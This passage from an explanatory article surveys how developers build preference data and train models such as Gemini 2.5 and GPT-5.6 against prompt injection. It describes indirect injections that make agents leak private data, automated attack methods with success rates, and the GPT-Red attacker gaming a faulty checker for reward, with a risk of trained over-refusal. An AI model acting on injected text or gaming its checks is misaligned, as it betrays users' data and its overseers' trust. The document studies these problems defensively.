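Meta collected far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), with 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote prompts and compared responses from two variants of the model. Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it learned from. That is a reason to collect new responses, even to the same prompts.

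Safety annotators had instructions to focus on adversarial prompts. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, so annotators could only rank one unsafe response above another. Meta's next project, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), partly addressed this by including edited responses, ranked above both originals.

The data changed as the models improved. Later Llama 2 batches contained more conversations with several turns, and annotators more often rated the two responses as nearly equal, which makes a pair hard to learn from. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of helpfulness pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible. Llama 3 went through six rounds of fresh annotation. Its prompts and responses were longer than Llama 2's, which Meta's researchers took as a sign that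 the tasks were more complex.

Meta also reported that the third version of its Llama 2 chat model, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem, though Meta published no figures for this.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, found no information more recent than 2022 on how Anthropic selected its prompts or how much preference data it collected.

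### Google DeepMind: attacks in Gemini's training data

An agent that summarizes email has to read text from strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in a message to the model itself.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks:

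1. The researchers generated varied conversations in which a model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Automated attackers searched for injections that made the model disclose the data, and the researchers inserted thousands of successful ones into the conversations.
3. A model answered again with an added warning not to reveal private information. A filter kept answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.
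4. Gemini learned to imitate those answers, and also trained on attacks by reinforcement learning.

ReverseGen, one of the academic methods, obtained its safe answers in much the same way.

The table shows how often three automated attack methods obtained a passport number. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
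|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in the attack success rate, which matches the fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The relative reduction was 53%. The rate fell by about 47 points for each tool, which suggests that the training carried over to a tool it hadn't covered. But a real attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool.

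The attackers in the table searched for weaknesses in each model separately. Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These prompts had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness if they had used only these prompts.

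In the hardest case, TAP with the calendar tool, a simple warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate more than the training did, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that a user may sometimes want the agent to share private information.

Shi and colleagues didn't compare Gemini 2.5 with a version trained without the attacks, so these results also reflect every other difference between the two models. Those differences may have hidden some of the benefit of training on the attacks. The researchers found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability reduced the improvement against readable attacks.

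### OpenAI: from a browser agent to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker drafts an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would react, and revises the draft. OpenAI then trains the agent, prioritizing attacks that still succeed. It released a model trained this way to all Atlas users but didn't publish a figure for how much the training helped.

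Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger effort. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker and several defenders train together, as in the academic attacker-defender games:

1. The system picks a task, such as finding a document, and one of the defenders.
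2. It picks a piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the task.
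6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, so the text around an attack should resemble real use, which limits prompt drift. Adversarial intent doesn't count as drift here, because a deployed agent will meet people who want it to fail, although their attacks may not look like GPT-Red's. Using several defenders helped keep the attacks varied. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies.

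The attackers also learned to exploit faulty checks. In one example, the defender was told to avoid Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program would count Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker could earn its reward from a reasonable reply. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Training the defender on such cases without correcting the checker could teach it to refuse to write Chinese.

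The best evidence for targeting comes from a smaller experiment on direct injections. It compared three attackers for training a defender, a small GPT-5-series model: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test drafts on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. This comparison is close to the control that most developers' reports lack, but it doesn't show how much the production model gained.

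OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate training prompts for that model, GPT-5.6. The researchers split one set of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. The table gives results from the paper and the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026).

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
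| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for that competition | None succeeded |
| Indirect injections held out of training, including stronger attacks, new datasets and coding tasks | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

Even at a failure rate of 0.05%, or one attack in 2,000, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Protection was much less complete on the held-out tests, although errors in some of them make a score of 100% impossible. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6, but it had been trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better, and the researchers expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers.

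OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had probably helped to train the older model too, so the result doesn't compare training with generated attacks to training without them. The paper dates the use of GPT-Red in training to GPT-5.2, and the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.

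OpenAI says the training left normal abilities unaffected and that the company also tested for over-refusal, though its announcement gives no figures for either. Requiring the defender to complete its task should discourage it from refusing, but some legitimate tasks depend on obeying text in a document. A user who says "Follow the setup steps in this file" would get little help from an agent that had learned to ignore every instruction in a file. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to obtain harmful content.

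### Generated attacks used for testing

Developers also generate attacks to evaluate finished models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest agent-safety gains over Claude Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. A later Anthropic card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. These results show that the models improved on the tests, but not what training caused the improvement.

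Test results can still influence later training. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it is working to correct weaknesses, including some in child safety, when it trains future models. It could do this by writing new prompts about the same weaknesses, without training on the test prompts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, so the company evidently also uses attacks in training.

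If test prompts enter the training data, a model can score higher without becoming more robust to new attacks. Gray Swan, a security startup, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*). Average scores can also hide failures that independent tests reveal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attacks, but more failures remained than the aggregate figures suggested.

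### Missing baselines and unpublished failures

The accounts from Google DeepMind and OpenAI show that developers train deployed models on generated attacks, and the GPT-Red paper shows that at least one company spends heavily on it. To measure the effect of these attacks, a developer would also have to train the same model once without them and once with the same number of attacks from a generator that hadn't adapted to the model. The second baseline matters because untargeted prompts produced most of the safety improvement in AdvGame. Two more full production runs would be expensive, but a developer could make the comparison on a smaller model, as OpenAI partly did.

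Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have little commercial reason to describe a round of adversarial training that failed or made a product less useful. The published cases are therefore probably better than average. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Developers could make their reports more informative by counting distinct strategies as well as prompts, and publishing the rate at which harmless requests fail after each round of training.

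Developers have published much less about everyday requests than about attacks. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 concern attacks, while the detailed descriptions of prompts for general helpfulness cover prompts that people wrote between 2022 and 2024. Companies may already generate emails, tax questions and recipe requests that target their models' current weaknesses, but they haven't published results that would let outsiders judge whether this works.
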